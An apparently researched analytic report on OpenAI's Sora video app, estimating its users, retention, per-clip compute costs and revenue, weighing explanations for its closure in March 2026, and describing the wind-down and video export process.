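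ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026. Even at 3 million people, Sora's audience would have been about a third of one percent of that.

### How many people came back

Retention is a more direct test of whether people still wanted the app after the novelty passed, and there are again two sets of figures. In December 2025, Moore and Moore wrote that Sensor Tower estimated Sora's 30-day retention at below 8%, compared with more than 30% for the top consumer apps. After the closure announcement, much lower figures attributed to Olivia Moore circulated. TVREV's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora, NewFronts Take Performance Literally* gives the fullest version of them.

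| Time since installing | Share still using Sora |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 10% |
| 7 days | 2% |
| 30 days | 1% |
| 60 days | Close to 0% |

If these figures are right, nine out of ten people did not open the app the day after they installed it. RCTV attributes the 7-day and 30-day figures to Sensor Tower, via Moore. Neither RCTV nor TVREV gives the date of the data, the countries covered or the sample size. The data includes a 60-day figure, so it cannot be from before late November 2025, two months after the launch.

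The two figures are compatible, but a firm that had measured 1% would not normally report it as "below 8%". The firms may have defined retention differently. A strict measure counts only people who open the app on the thirtieth day, whereas a looser one might count anyone who opens it around then or later. Someone who made a video every Saturday would often be counted only under the looser measure.

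The invitation system could also have lowered the result. Someone who installed the app in October and gave up because it needed a code would count as a lost user without ever having tried it. If the sample came mostly from those weeks, the result reflects the shortage of codes as well as people's opinion of Sora.

### Checking the figures against one another

A rough calculation shows that these figures cannot all be measures of the same thing. Appfigures' estimates for September to January total 9.6 million installs. If 1% of those people were still using Sora on a given day, it had 96,000 daily users. January's 1.2 million downloads average about 39,000 a day, and counting all of those as users too raises the total to only 135,000. That is far below the Journal's 500,000 and less than a twentieth of Moore's 3 million.

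It is also too low to fit Sensor Tower's own monthly figure. Even if each of the 4.7 million monthly users in March had opened the app on only one day, the daily average would have been about 150,000. The 1% figure could be right for one early group of installers, but not for everyone who had ever installed the app.

The higher retention estimate fits better. With 9.6 million installs, 8% retention would mean 768,000 daily users, and 5% would mean 480,000. These are rough estimates, since people who had installed the app months earlier would probably have been less active than those who had installed it 30 days before. But they are close to the numbers from Similarweb and the Journal, which did not depend on retention. For Sora to have had 3 million daily users, 31% of everyone who had installed it would have had to open it each day, a share comparable to that of the best consumer apps.

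The best estimate is that Sora peaked at about a million daily users in November and had around half a million when OpenAI decided to close it. The second number is less certain because it depends heavily on one newspaper's report. At least nine out of ten people who installed Sora were not using it a month later.

### The people who stayed

Sensor Tower found that users spent an average of 13 minutes a day on Sora and 90 on TikTok. The Financial Times reported the figures in December, according to Ben's Bites' *OpenAI hopes the Disney deal boosts Sora*. Xin and colleagues took the Sora figure as a sign that people tried the app and left, but an average among a day's users is weak evidence of that because it excludes people who have already left. Time spent was also not OpenAI's stated goal, and people could close the app while it generated a clip. Thirteen minutes a day was poor for an app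 meant to compete for TikTok's audience, but respectable for a tool that made short jokes to send to friends.

Observers described the remaining users very differently. Broderick and Bumas saw a familiar pattern in AI products, in which ordinary people get bored and leave behind "obsessed power users and trolls". According to TBPN Digest, Moore thought Sora had survived as a creative tool, helped by its cameos, and that people were privately sharing videos that worked only as in-jokes. Altman had noticed something similar in the first week. Neither side offered a breakdown of who the users were or what they made.

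Whether Sora had enough users depends partly on what OpenAI wanted. Luminate's *Sayonara, Sora! Say Hello to Hollywood's Uncertain Future Licensing to AI Giants* (2026) rounded Sensor Tower's March figure up to 5 million monthly users and called it a base "big enough to build on" with more patience. Download figures lend this some support. The app had only about 1.1 million downloads in February, so if March was similar, more than 3 million of that month's users had installed it earlier and opened it again. Some may have returned only after learning on 24 March that it was closing. Kling had about 3 million more monthly users than Sora, even though Sensor Tower's figure for Kling excludes the Chinese app stores where many of its users in China would have found it.

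## What the videos cost and what the app earned

Even half a million daily users were expensive to serve, because each clip took far more compute than a written answer from ChatGPT. An outside estimate put Sora's costs at $15 million a day, while an unnamed source told the Wall Street Journal that the app was losing about $1 million a day. Users spent only about $2.1 million on extra clips over the app's life.

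### Why video takes so much compute

A chatbot usually writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes through the model. A video model instead processes the whole clip many times as it removes the noise.

OpenAI never published how much compute a Sora 2 clip needed, but in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025) measured several open models on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, focusing on a model called Wan 2.1. By their formula, a five-second clip at 1280 by 720 pixels has about 76,500 pieces, and the model processes each piece 50 times, for a total of 3.8 million, compared with 500 tokens for the chatbot's answer. The model also compares every piece with every other, so doubling the length of a clip roughly quadruples the work.

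The larger version of Wan 2.1 needed 31 minutes on one H100 to make that clip. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the clip costs about a dollar. Another open model, LTX-Video, made a five-second clip at a lower resolution in under ten seconds, for about half a cent. These costs differ by a factor of nearly 200, so nobody outside OpenAI could work out the cost of a Sora clip from its length alone.

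Users of an ordinary video app film their clips at their own expense. The company pays to store and deliver the clips, and can sell advertising to viewers. On Sora, OpenAI also paid to generate each clip, whether or not anyone watched it. It therefore spent more per active user when the feed encouraged people to make more clips.

Three days after the launch, Altman wrote that people were making far more videos than OpenAI had expected, many for tiny audiences, and that the company would "have to somehow make money for video generation." In his Stratechery interview a few days later, he said no advertising model could pay for memes made for three friends. If a clip costs $1.30 to make and three people see it, advertisers would have to pay 43 cents a view to cover the cost. At one cent a view, the clip would need 130 views.

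### Free limits and paid clips

At launch, OpenAI promised free users "generous limits". By the end of October, free, ChatGPT Plus and Teams users could make 30 clips a day, and Pro users could make 100, according to Storyboard18's *Sora no longer fully free as OpenAI introduces paid credits*.

On 30 October 2025, Bill Peebles announced that users could buy packs of ten extra clips for $4, with no limit on the number of packs. He wrote that he was amazed by how much the heaviest users wanted to make, but that "the economics are currently completely unsustainable." Engadget's *OpenAI now sells extra Sora credits for $4* (2025) also quotes his warning that the free limit would have to come down as the app grew, because OpenAI would not have enough GPUs, the chips that run its models.

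Four weeks later, OpenAI cut the free limit from 30 clips a day to six. "Our gpus are melting," Peebles wrote in a post reproduced in TechRadar's *OpenAI and Google quietly limit free Sora, Nano Banana Pro* (2025). Plus and Pro subscribers kept their limits. The last column of the table uses the outside estimate of $1.30 a clip.

| Account | Monthly price | Clips a day from 30 October | Clips a day from 28 November | Cost of the later daily limit at $1.30 a clip |
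|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 30 | 6 | $7.80 |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | 30 | 30 | $39 |
| ChatGPT Pro | $200 | 100 | 100 | $130 |

At that cost, a Plus subscriber who made 30 clips in one day would use up more than a month's fee, and a Pro subscriber who made 100 a day would do so on the second day. Most people surely made far fewer, but subscription fees could cover the cost of the videos only if they did.

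OpenAI's *Sora 2 Pro* lists developer prices of 30 to 70 cents a second, depending on resolution, for the higher-quality model that Pro subscribers could use. At the top rate, a 25-second clip would cost a developer $17.50, and a dozen would cost more than the monthly Pro subscription.

### The estimate of $15 million a day

Forbes published the higher figure in late 2025, and other outlets repeated it. Windows Central quoted the reasoning of an analyst named Mathivanan, who assumed that a ten-second clip took about 40 minutes of GPU time, or eight to ten minutes on four GPUs running at once, and that a GPU rented for just under $2 an hour. Each clip would therefore cost about $1.30. To calculate a daily total, Forbes started with an estimated 4.5 million app users and had to assume how many videos they made.

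A ten-second clip probably cost OpenAI less than $1.30 to make. Forbes thought OpenAI's price for developers supported the $1.30 figure, assuming that OpenAI was not adding a profit margin. But OpenAI charged developers 10 cents a second for the standard model, or $1 for ten seconds. If a clip cost $1.30, OpenAI was losing 30 cents on each one it sold to a developer and 90 cents on each one in a $4 pack. Companies do sell below cost to win customers, but it would be odd for a company so short of chips to sell an unlimited number of packs at less than a third of what they cost to supply.

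Forbes's user count is a bigger weakness. It may include everyone who had installed the app, since Appfigures' monthly estimates imply about 4.5 million downloads by mid-November. Only about a million people opened the phone app on a given day.

### The reported loss of $1 million a day

*The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), the Wall Street Journal's account of the closure, reported that Sora was losing "roughly a million dollars a day", citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter. It did not say which months the figure covered or whether it included staff, moderation or the training of new models.

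A loss is costs minus income, so if the Journal's report is right, Sora must have cost more than $1 million a day. Kotaku and The Decoder both described the loss as a cost, though Kotaku also quoted the Journal's sentence accurately.

If Sora lost $1 million a day, closing it would not necessarily save OpenAI that much cash. A company that has bought or reserved chips pays for them whether it uses them or not. OpenAI could charge the cost of its chips to Sora in its accounts, but closing Sora would mostly free them for other uses.

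### How many clips the money would buy

Dividing each daily figure by $1.30 gives the number of clips it would pay for. The middle row is calculated from Rohan Sahai's early count of almost seven million videos a day.

| Daily cost | Clips a day at $1.30 | Clips per person with 1 million daily users | Clips per person with 500,000 daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | 11.5 million | 11.5 | 23 |
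| $9.1 million | 7 million | 7 | 14 |
| $1 million | 770,000 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The $15 million figure implies more clips than the app's users probably made. Even at the peak of a million daily users, each would have had to average 11.5 clips a day. If only a third of them made clips, as one reading of Altman's early figure suggests, each creator would have had to average about 35 a day, more than the free limit of 30. The total is also well above Sahai's count. People who used only the website would account for some of the difference.

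By early 2026, the app had fewer than 500,000 daily users, according to Similarweb data cited by Jin and Toonkel. Those users would each have had to make at least 23 clips a day to reach 11.5 million, but free users could make only six. The lower volume of 770,000 fits the user count much better, at one or two clips per person.

The two figures probably describe different periods. If Sahai's count and the $1.30 were both right, the clips cost about $9 million a day to make in the early weeks. The number of daily users then roughly halved and OpenAI cut the free limit by 80%, so the bill could have been much lower by the time the Journal's source described it.

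If most of the loss came from making videos, the Journal's figure also makes a very low cost per clip unlikely. At 20 cents a clip, $1 million a day would pay for five million clips, or ten for each of 500,000 users. At 50 cents, it would pay for two million, or four each, which is high but possible. A cost between 50 cents and $1.30 fits the available figures best. The cost could have been lower if much of the loss came from staff or training.

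### What users paid

Users spent $540,000 in the app in December 2025, its best month, and $367,000 in January, according to Appfigures' estimates in Dataconomy (2026). That is about $17,400 a day in December and $11,800 a day in January. Neowin reports a total of $1.4 million up to the end of January, including $1.1 million from the United States.

Subtracting December and January from that total leaves about $490,000 for 30 October to the end of November. So in the month after OpenAI cut the free limit by 80%, users' spending rose by only about 10%, then fell by a third the month after that. Fewer new people were joining by then, which would have held sales down, but there is little sign that the tighter limit turned many free users into paying ones.

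EcomCrew's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Six Months After Its Viral Launch* (2026) puts lifetime purchases at about $2.1 million. This is plausible, since it implies sales of roughly $350,000 a month in February and March. At a loss of $1 million a day, $2.1 million would have covered about two days. OpenAI received less than users spent on these purchases, because Apple and Google take a commission on them.

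Peebles had imagined that copyright owners might one day charge extra for cameos of popular characters. But three days before the closure announcement, the only in-app purchase listed on the App Store was still ten videos for $4, according to App Pricing Lab.

The app-store totals therefore leave out ChatGPT subscriptions, which *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* says brought in most of Sora's revenue. This is plausible, because 27,000 people paying $20 a month for Plus would have matched the app's best month of sales. But it is hard to decide how much of a subscription to credit to Sora. Someone who paid for ChatGPT to write code and occasionally made a video would probably have subscribed without Sora. OpenAI never said how many people joined for Sora or stayed because of it.

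### What it would have taken to break even

If each paid clip has to cover the cost of the free ones as well as its own, the price needed to break even is:

price of a paid clip = cost of a clip × (all clips ÷ paid clips)

At 40 cents each, December's sales of $540,000 came to 1.35 million clips, or about 43,500 a day. If users made 770,000 clips a day in total and each cost $1.30 to make, there were almost 18 clips for every one they bought. To cover the cost of them all, a paid clip would have had to sell for about $23, and a pack of ten for $230 instead of $4.

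A different estimate of the cost per clip hardly changes this answer. If clips cost 65 cents, $1 million would pay for twice as many, and each paid clip would have to cover the cost of twice as many free ones. However, the calculation combines December's sales with a loss the Journal reported in March. It also assumes that people would buy as many clips at the higher price, when in fact they would buy fewer.

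If OpenAI had kept charging 40 cents a clip and giving away the same number for free, the average cost of a clip would have had to fall by 98%, from $1.30 to about 2.3 cents, for the company to break even on clips. With January's lower sales, it would have had to fall by 99%.

Ending free clips would have made it much easier to break even, because the price of each clip would only have had to cover its own cost. At a cost of $1.30 per clip and with a 30% app-store commission, that price would have been about $1.86, or $18.60 for ten. But charging nearly $2 per clip would have driven away many of the social app's users, and those who stayed would have had fewer clips to watch.

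Subscriptions could have paid for the free clips instead. To cover $1 million a day, OpenAI would have needed about 1.5 million Plus subscribers, or 150,000 Pro subscribers, who would not have paid for ChatGPT without Sora. Bloomberg reported that the phone app had 4.7 million monthly users in March, so almost a third of them would have had to subscribe to Plus just for Sora. If OpenAI's reported loss had already subtracted subscription income, it would have needed this many subscribers on top of those it already had.

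LTX-Video's ten-second run suggests that a much cheaper model was technically possible, but OpenAI would have had to keep the quality that had attracted people to Sora. OpenAI's price for developers gave no sign of such a saving, as it was still 10 cents a second when the company switched off the API in September 2026.

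## Why OpenAI closed it: the competing explanations

OpenAI said it was closing Sora because it needed the compute for other work. The timing and most of the reporting from inside the company support this. But a compute shortage explains only why OpenAI had to cut something. It probably chose Sora because the app had few regular users and earned little, and because work on video did not improve the language models behind ChatGPT.

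### What OpenAI's leaders said

Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) quotes the official one-sentence explanation of 24 March 2026. A spokesperson said that "as we focus and compute demand grows," the Sora researchers would keep working on world simulation "to advance robotics that will help people solve real-world, physical tasks."

OpenAI at first said goodbye "to Sora" in its farewell post on X. About an hour later it changed this to "the Sora app", according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform*. The new wording made the decision sound narrower than it was, because OpenAI was also closing the API and Altman had told staff that ChatGPT would not get video.

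OpenAI was interested in robotics and simulation before it decided to close the app. In its launch post six months earlier, it had already presented video models as a route to AI that understands the physical world. But its researchers had been able to pursue that goal while the app was running, so the robotics plan explains what the team would do next much better than it explains why OpenAI closed the app.

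A week later, Greg Brockman gave Alex Kantrowitz a fuller answer in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said the company had ranked everything it could build and put a personal assistant and an AI that could solve hard problems at the top, but it would not have enough compute even for those two. He called Sora's models "incredible", but "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT language models. Keeping Sora would have required OpenAI to continue developing two kinds of system, each with its own research and demand for chips.

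OpenAI kept ChatGPT's image generator, although people also use it for entertainment. Brockman said this was because it was very popular and was built on the same GPT architecture as the language models. Kantrowitz also asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on that architecture. "Absolutely, yes," Brockman said, but he thought the company had to make a bet.

Altman's explanation on 2 April was "It's all about compute," according to iHeartMedia. He said OpenAI had been discussing moving Sora into ChatGPT "before the compute crunch came", and also mentioned the unwelcome incentives the move would have created. Those incentives might explain why he didn't want a video feed competing for attention inside ChatGPT, but they can't explain why OpenAI closed the API, which had no feed.

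In July, Altman said on the podcast *Relentless* that he had made himself "get addicted to TikTok" to learn how it worked while OpenAI was building Sora. He deleted it after scrolling for three hours one Saturday. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, added in the headline that OpenAI had killed Sora "for the same reason", but according to the article's summary, Sora consumed too much compute. The headline's explanation also fits the dates poorly, because Altman was already warning about addictive feeds on the day he launched the app.

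### The account from inside the company

The most detailed account, by Jin and Toonkel, appeared in the Wall Street Journal on 29 March. They reported that OpenAI was weeks away from finishing a new AI model, code-named Spud, and needed chips for the coding and business products that would run on it. Axios relayed a report that the initial development of Spud was already complete. Both reports can be right, because Brockman described Spud as a new base model, which OpenAI would then improve with further training. Altman told staff that Spud "can really accelerate the economy", according to *OpenAI just killed Sora as company readies IPO and new 'Spud' model* in Tom's Guide.

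OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic, whose coding tool, Claude Code, had won over many software engineers. Brockman admitted that OpenAI's models had done well in programming competitions but had lagged behind on the messy code of real companies, though he said OpenAI had since caught up. Jin and Toonkel reported that OpenAI had fallen further behind before the closure, and that executives realized they had to put more resources into coding tools. OpenAI also planned to go public, which gave executives another reason to scrutinize what each product cost.

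The Sora team was about to start training a new model that would generate video in ChatGPT. OpenAI cancelled the training after working out what it would cost. The Journal described video models as far more expensive to create than language models, but gave no figures. The cancellation meant OpenAI had given up on the next model as well as the current app.

The Sora team was poorly placed to defend its share of the chips. It belonged to a world simulation group under Aditya Ramesh, which worked separately from the researchers who built ChatGPT's language models. The team kept its work so private that some former employees called it a startup within a startup. An internal dashboard showed OpenAI's researchers how many chips each group had, and the size of Sora's share surprised some of them. Video tools made little money and did not improve the language models.

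Jin and Toonkel linked the project's growth to the competition for AI researchers. In spring 2025 Meta made Bill Peebles an offer, and OpenAI kept him with a raise. Soon afterwards he took charge of training a new video model and building the app. The Journal did not report that OpenAI approved the app to keep him, but a company trying to keep a researcher has a reason to be generous with his project.

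Much of this account comes from unnamed sources, though its central claim about chips matches what Brockman and Altman said on the record. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company preparing to sell shares would much rather say that demand for its other products had used up its chips than that people had lost interest in Sora. The order of events is therefore a useful check.

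### Two weeks in March

On 10 March, two weeks before OpenAI announced the closure, The Information reported that the company would soon put Sora into ChatGPT (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Plans To Launch Its Sora Video Tool in ChatGPT*). Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to add Sora video generation to ChatGPT* added that the separate app would continue. OpenAI was also testing a business version of Sora, which Disney expected to use for marketing and special effects as early as that spring. By 24 March, OpenAI had dropped all of these plans. Siegler's *So Long, Sora* says the decision apparently surprised even the people working on Sora.

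Most of the rival explanations involve pressures that had been building for months. Downloads had been falling since December, and the copyright filters dated from October. Neither explains why OpenAI would plan to expand Sora in early March and abandon it two weeks later. The approach of Spud and the decision about the training run do explain it, because Spud and the training run needed chips at about the same time. The ChatGPT plan may already have been in doubt when The Information reported it, in which case the reversal was less sudden than it appeared.

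Moving Sora into ChatGPT would have solved its shortage of users, but it would also have been very expensive and worsened the shortage of chips. If 1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had each made one ten-second clip a day, they would have produced 9 million clips a day, more than the Sora app's users were making in its busy early weeks. At OpenAI's price for developers, those clips would have cost $9 million a day.

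OpenAI kept the app open for another month and the API for another six, which seems to count against the explanation that it urgently needed the chips. But cancelling the training run saved chips without taking anything away from existing users, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that OpenAI had begun moving chips from Sora to Spud before the announcement. Developers using the API also needed time to change their software, and they at least paid for the clips they made.

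Sora's losses matter less than many accounts of the closure suggest. Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* concluded that "it simply comes down to OpenAI realizing Sora would never be profitable." The Journal's figure of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, about 1.5% of the $25 billion in annual revenue that Sacra estimated for OpenAI. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reports that on the day of the announcement, OpenAI also said it was raising another $10 billion, which took its latest funding round above $120 billion. OpenAI could afford the loss, but it could not buy enough chips at short notice, so each chip that made videos was unavailable for a product that might earn more.

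OpenAI had also put aside an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Fidji Simo, a senior executive, had told staff that they could not miss their chance "because we are distracted by side quests" and had to get productivity right, above all for businesses. This supports the explanation that OpenAI closed Sora as part of a wider effort to focus on fewer projects.

### Too few people came back

OpenAI gives ChatGPT to hundreds of millions of people for free, so it was willing to lose money on users it wanted to keep. If Sora had been as popular as TikTok, OpenAI would surely have tried to find chips for it. But at least nine in ten people had stopped using the app within a month of installing it. A social feed also needs a steady supply of new posts, and Engadget, citing The Information, wrote that only a small number of users shared their videos publicly.

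One possible reason is that people "love creating but don't necessarily enjoy consuming others' AI content", according to an interview summary on StationLM. That would explain why the app could delight people on their first evening and bore them by the end of the month, and why clips did well in private messages, where viewers knew the person in the video.

Low usage removed OpenAI's main reason for tolerating the chip shortage, but it didn't cause the shortage, which more users would have made worse. Low usage also doesn't explain why OpenAI closed the API, whose customers didn't need the app. If only the feed had failed, OpenAI could have closed it and kept selling the model.

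### Whether the copyright limits drove people away

On this view, Sora was most fun when it would generate anyone's favourite cartoon characters. OpenAI started blocking them within days, and the Disney characters that might have replaced them never arrived. The most successful reposts of Sora clips on other platforms all came from the first week or two, before or soon after the filters tightened. Briefly's *OpenAI reportedly plans to add Sora video generation to ChatGPT*, a summary of the Engadget article, links falling engagement to limits on the number and kinds of videos people could make.

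The dates don't fit the simplest version of this argument, because the filters tightened in October and downloads peaked in November. Field quotes Sensor Tower figures of 4.8 million downloads in October, 6.1 million in November and 3.2 million in December. These support Olivia Moore's figure of about 6 million for the peak. They are much higher than Appfigures' estimates, but both firms put the peak in November.

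The filters may still have hurt the app, even though the Android launch pushed downloads to a peak in November. Downloads count new users, and the filters would mainly have annoyed people who already had the app. OpenAI could check this by comparing its earliest users who made clips of famous characters with those who mostly made cameos. If the first group left much sooner after the filters arrived, the filters did real damage.

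The cut in free clips at the end of November, which OpenAI blamed on a shortage of chips, may have mattered too. Downloads fell sharply soon afterwards, though the weekly total had already peaked in the middle of that month. EOSHD's *Users are complaining OpenAI wreaked Sora 2* reported that some users also suspected OpenAI of reducing the model's quality to save compute, but this was not measured. If stricter limits drove people away, the shortage of compute may have been hurting Sora months before it became the official reason for closing it.

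Copyright limits are a poor explanation for the end of the business version. A studio such as Disney could supply its own characters.

### Whether rivals had better models

By the time of the closure, Sora 2 Pro ranked 19th on the text-to-video leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* put it well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. Fewer than 18 companies may have been ahead of OpenAI, since one company can have several models on the leaderboard. Even so, the ranking was low for a model that reviewers had praised six months earlier.

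Trevor Harries-Jones is on the board of the Render Network Foundation, a nonprofit whose platform lets creators compare AI video tools. He told Field that it was "very simple to switch between" models and said of OpenAI that "there wasn't anything that they were winning". He guessed that the speed of the competition probably explained the closure.

This argument explains the API's closure better than weak use of the app does. Developers and film-makers compare models before they pay for one, and they had several better choices. The argument applies less well to the app's ordinary users, who are unlikely to check a leaderboard before putting a friend into a silly video. Sensor Tower's Seema Shah, though, suggested to Field that competition might explain the fall in downloads. Shah was most struck that downloads fell while the app was opening in new countries, which should have raised them.

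The ranking also helps explain the cancelled training run. OpenAI could have kept Sora 2 going for a while, but it would have continued to slip in the ranking as newer models came out. To catch up, OpenAI would have had to pay for a successor, which would have used many of the same scarce chips as its language models.

### Whether Meta, TikTok and YouTube already owned the audience

In autumn 2025, Ben Thompson of Stratechery wrote that YouTube was making AI video tools for people who already made videos, Meta was offering AI videos to watch passively, and OpenAI had the app that was easiest for ordinary people to use. YouTube and Meta could show AI videos to the audiences they already had. OpenAI had to persuade people to open a new app every day, even though the best Sora clips also appeared on apps they already used.

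Sacra argues that the big platforms had an advantage in training as well. It estimates that the video platforms of ByteDance, Google and Kuaishou each receive about 1,000 terabytes of new video a day, along with data on how people respond to it. OpenAI had to make deals with other companies to get comparable material. On this account, these three companies were always likely to have both the better models and the larger audiences.

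These advantages existed in September 2025 and did not stop Sora from reaching the top of the App Store, but they help explain why it could not hold people's attention afterwards. However, OpenAI also had a huge audience in ChatGPT, and in early March it reportedly planned to use it. If Altman's account is right, OpenAI gave up that plan mainly because it lacked compute rather than viewers.

A video company can make money without a social network. Sacra estimates annual revenue of $300 million for Higgsfield and $90 million for Runway, both of which sell tools for making and editing AI video. Sora had no proper editor, so users could not easily turn clips into a finished piece. OpenAI could have built one and focused on paying professionals. Instead, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership*, Sora may have had too many roles, as a leading video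 model, a feed and a test of licensing deals.

### Whether the legal and brand risks were too high

In six months, Sora had led to deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr., complaints from studios and a court order over the word "cameo". Some employees had warned before the launch that a social app built around engagement would hurt the company's brand, and others worried about safety. OpenAI was about to sell shares, which gave it good reason to drop a small product that might bring large lawsuits.

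The Decoder's summary of the Journal article mentioned "growing internal concerns" about the brand. The article itself, by Jin and Toonkel, places those concerns around the launch and does not report that they grew. Tangermann, in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, read the same article as ruling out both legal liability and large bills as the motive. That goes a little further than the Journal, which put the need for chips first but also reported that Sora was losing money and that executives were watching costs.

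OpenAI's behaviour is better evidence than either summary. After the worst of the protests in October, it brought Sora to Android and to more than a dozen new countries, agreed to license Disney's characters and planned to offer video to all ChatGPT users. The day before it announced the closure, it was still explaining how to make videos from photos of one's family. A company that had decided the risk was too high would have been cutting back. Closing the app also would not have protected OpenAI from claims over clips that people had already made.

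Of the competing explanations, legal concerns have the least support, though lawyers may have raised them in private, and such advice would be unlikely to leak.

### How the causes fit together

Most of these explanations can be true at once. The shortage of chips was very probably the immediate cause, because it explains both the timing and the decision to drop every video product together. Weak use and low revenue made Sora an obvious product to cut. Keeping a smaller Sora was unattractive because OpenAI would still have had to train a successor to compete with rival models. Copyright limits and the strength of TikTok and Instagram may have contributed indirectly, as reasons why so few people stayed.

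ChatGPT's image generator is the best comparison to Sora within OpenAI. It needed chips during the same shortage and faced similar copyright complaints, but OpenAI kept it. By Brockman's account, it differed from Sora in its popularity and its shared technology. It is unclear which of the two would have been enough to save Sora.

Events later in 2026 fit the view that OpenAI gave up Sora because of what it cost to run and develop, not because it thought the model was worthless. In the autumn, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that Peebles and Katzenberg, a veteran film executive, were starting a company to make video models for film-makers. The Information published *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* in October. *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), an account of that report by the Chinese technology site 智东西, said OpenAI was discussing a deal that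 would let the new company adapt and sell Sora in return for shares. The two sides had not settled whether the startup would receive the model itself. Such a deal could give OpenAI some of the profit from Sora while another company turned it into a business.

OpenAI's records could settle much of what remains uncertain. The dashboard would show what share of its chips Sora was using in early 2026. If it was 10%, closing Sora would have made a real difference to Spud, but at 1% the compute explanation would look more like a polite way to end a failed product. The forecast for the cancelled training run would show how much OpenAI expected to save by leaving video altogether, and API sales would show whether developers had also lost interest.

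The AI video feeds that outlasted Sora offer outsiders some evidence about why it closed. Meta's Vibes was still running when OpenAI closed Sora, according to Pixel Envy, and Meta could promote it to billions of people. If Vibes and similar feeds kept their users through the rest of 2026, people did want to watch AI video, and OpenAI lacked the chips or the audience to provide it. If those feeds lost their users too, even with Meta's advantages, more chips would probably not have saved the Sora app.

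## How the service was wound down and what happened to users' videos

OpenAI closed Sora in stages between March and September 2026. It gave app users about a month's notice and developers six months. People could still request copies of their videos after the app closed, and OpenAI announced no deadline for requests. By early December it had not said publicly whether it had deleted the remaining videos. The model may outlast them, because in October OpenAI was discussing a deal that would bring it back as a tool for film-makers.

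### The end of the first Sora

OpenAI withdrew the original Sora for American users on 13 March 2026. The app ran on older models and infrastructure, and OpenAI wanted to stop maintaining two versions, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), which reported the plan two weeks earlier. The change also ended image generation inside Sora, because Sora 2 made only video. OpenAI directed users who wanted images to ChatGPT.

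OpenAI did not move users' old work into the new version. "All images and videos will be removed," it warned in its forum notice, *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*, along with likes and remixes. To keep their work, users had to request an export from the settings menu of the Sora website, and OpenAI then emailed them a file. According to PiunikaWeb, this file combined their content from both versions of Sora and from ChatGPT, so someone looking for one clip from 2024 might have had to search through everything else to find it. Users who had trouble with the export could request their data through OpenAI's privacy portal.

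OpenAI also promised a "final export window", a limited period when users could request copies after it had fully retired the first Sora. It would email users before the window opened, and they would permanently lose anything they had not saved by the time it closed.

People in countries without Sora 2 could keep using the first Sora until the new version arrived, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI scales back Sora as it retires older video tools*. Sora 2 never arrived in Britain, so subscribers there apparently had neither version after the first Sora's website closed in April.

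### From the announcement to the closing dates

OpenAI was still adding features to Sora in the days before it announced the closure. On 12 March it let developers make longer clips, generate 1080p video with Sora 2 Pro, extend existing videos and submit requests in batches, according to the technology site TechInformed. On 19 March it added the first proper editor to the iPhone app and the website. The editor was available for 38 days. VentureBeat wrote that regular updates into the week of the announcement made the news "even more abrupt".

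OpenAI wrote in its farewell message on 24 March, "What you made with Sora mattered, and we know this news is disappointing" (AP, 2026). It said it would soon explain how people could preserve their creations. It gave app users no closing date that day, and the only detailed guidance available was for the first Sora, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI sunsets Sora app after 6 months of scrutiny* pointed out.

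VPNCentral checked OpenAI's support and developer pages that week and wrongly concluded that OpenAI was carrying out "a product reset" and narrowing its video business. The conclusion was reasonable, because OpenAI had not yet updated the pages, which still described Sora 2 as the default version.

In a notice dated 24 March on its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI told developers that the video API and the Sora 2 models would stop working on 24 September. It set the closing date for the app and website later in March. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* reported that they would close on 26 April, and OpenAI kept to both dates.

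App users had at most 33 days between the announcement and the closure, while developers had 184, the minimum under OpenAI's developer policy. In that policy, as it stood in August, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timetable. The policy does not cover consumer apps, although a person with hundreds of family videos in an app also needs time to move them.

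### Exporting videos

After the app closed, OpenAI changed its instructions for saving videos. In March it had advised people to download them from their Sora library before the closing date. According to Cliprise, a vendor of AI video tools, users did this by hovering over an item, opening the three-dot menu and choosing "Download".

Saving clips one at a time was easy enough for someone with 20. Thomas Dimson, the Sora engineer who had made about 11,000, would have needed more than 30 hours if each took ten seconds to save. The bulk export that OpenAI had recommended for the first Sora would have suited heavy users much better.

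By early June, OpenAI's help page listed a simpler method. Users went to a "sunset" page that the company had kept open on the Sora website, clicked "Export" and waited for an email saying the file was ready. The instructions were the same in late August.

| Date of the guidance | How to save videos | Access after closure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026, for the first Sora in the US | Request an export in the website's settings and receive a file by email | A limited final export window, with an email beforehand |
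| March 2026, for all of Sora | Download items from the Sora library | OpenAI had not decided whether to offer a final window |
| June and August 2026 | Click "Export" on the sunset page and wait for an email | Exports still available, with a final window possible later |

People who missed the April date could therefore still get their videos, at least until late August. In March, The Decoder had reported that OpenAI had not decided whether to offer an export window after the shutdown.

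OpenAI's messages after the closure also differed in urgency. In *Sora Is Gone*, the blogger bob3160 (2026) quoted the on-screen notice: "Sora is no longer available. You can export your data at any time." On its help page, OpenAI recommended exporting "as soon as possible" and warned that it would eventually delete everything. Someone who saw only the on-screen notice could reasonably have put off exporting their data.

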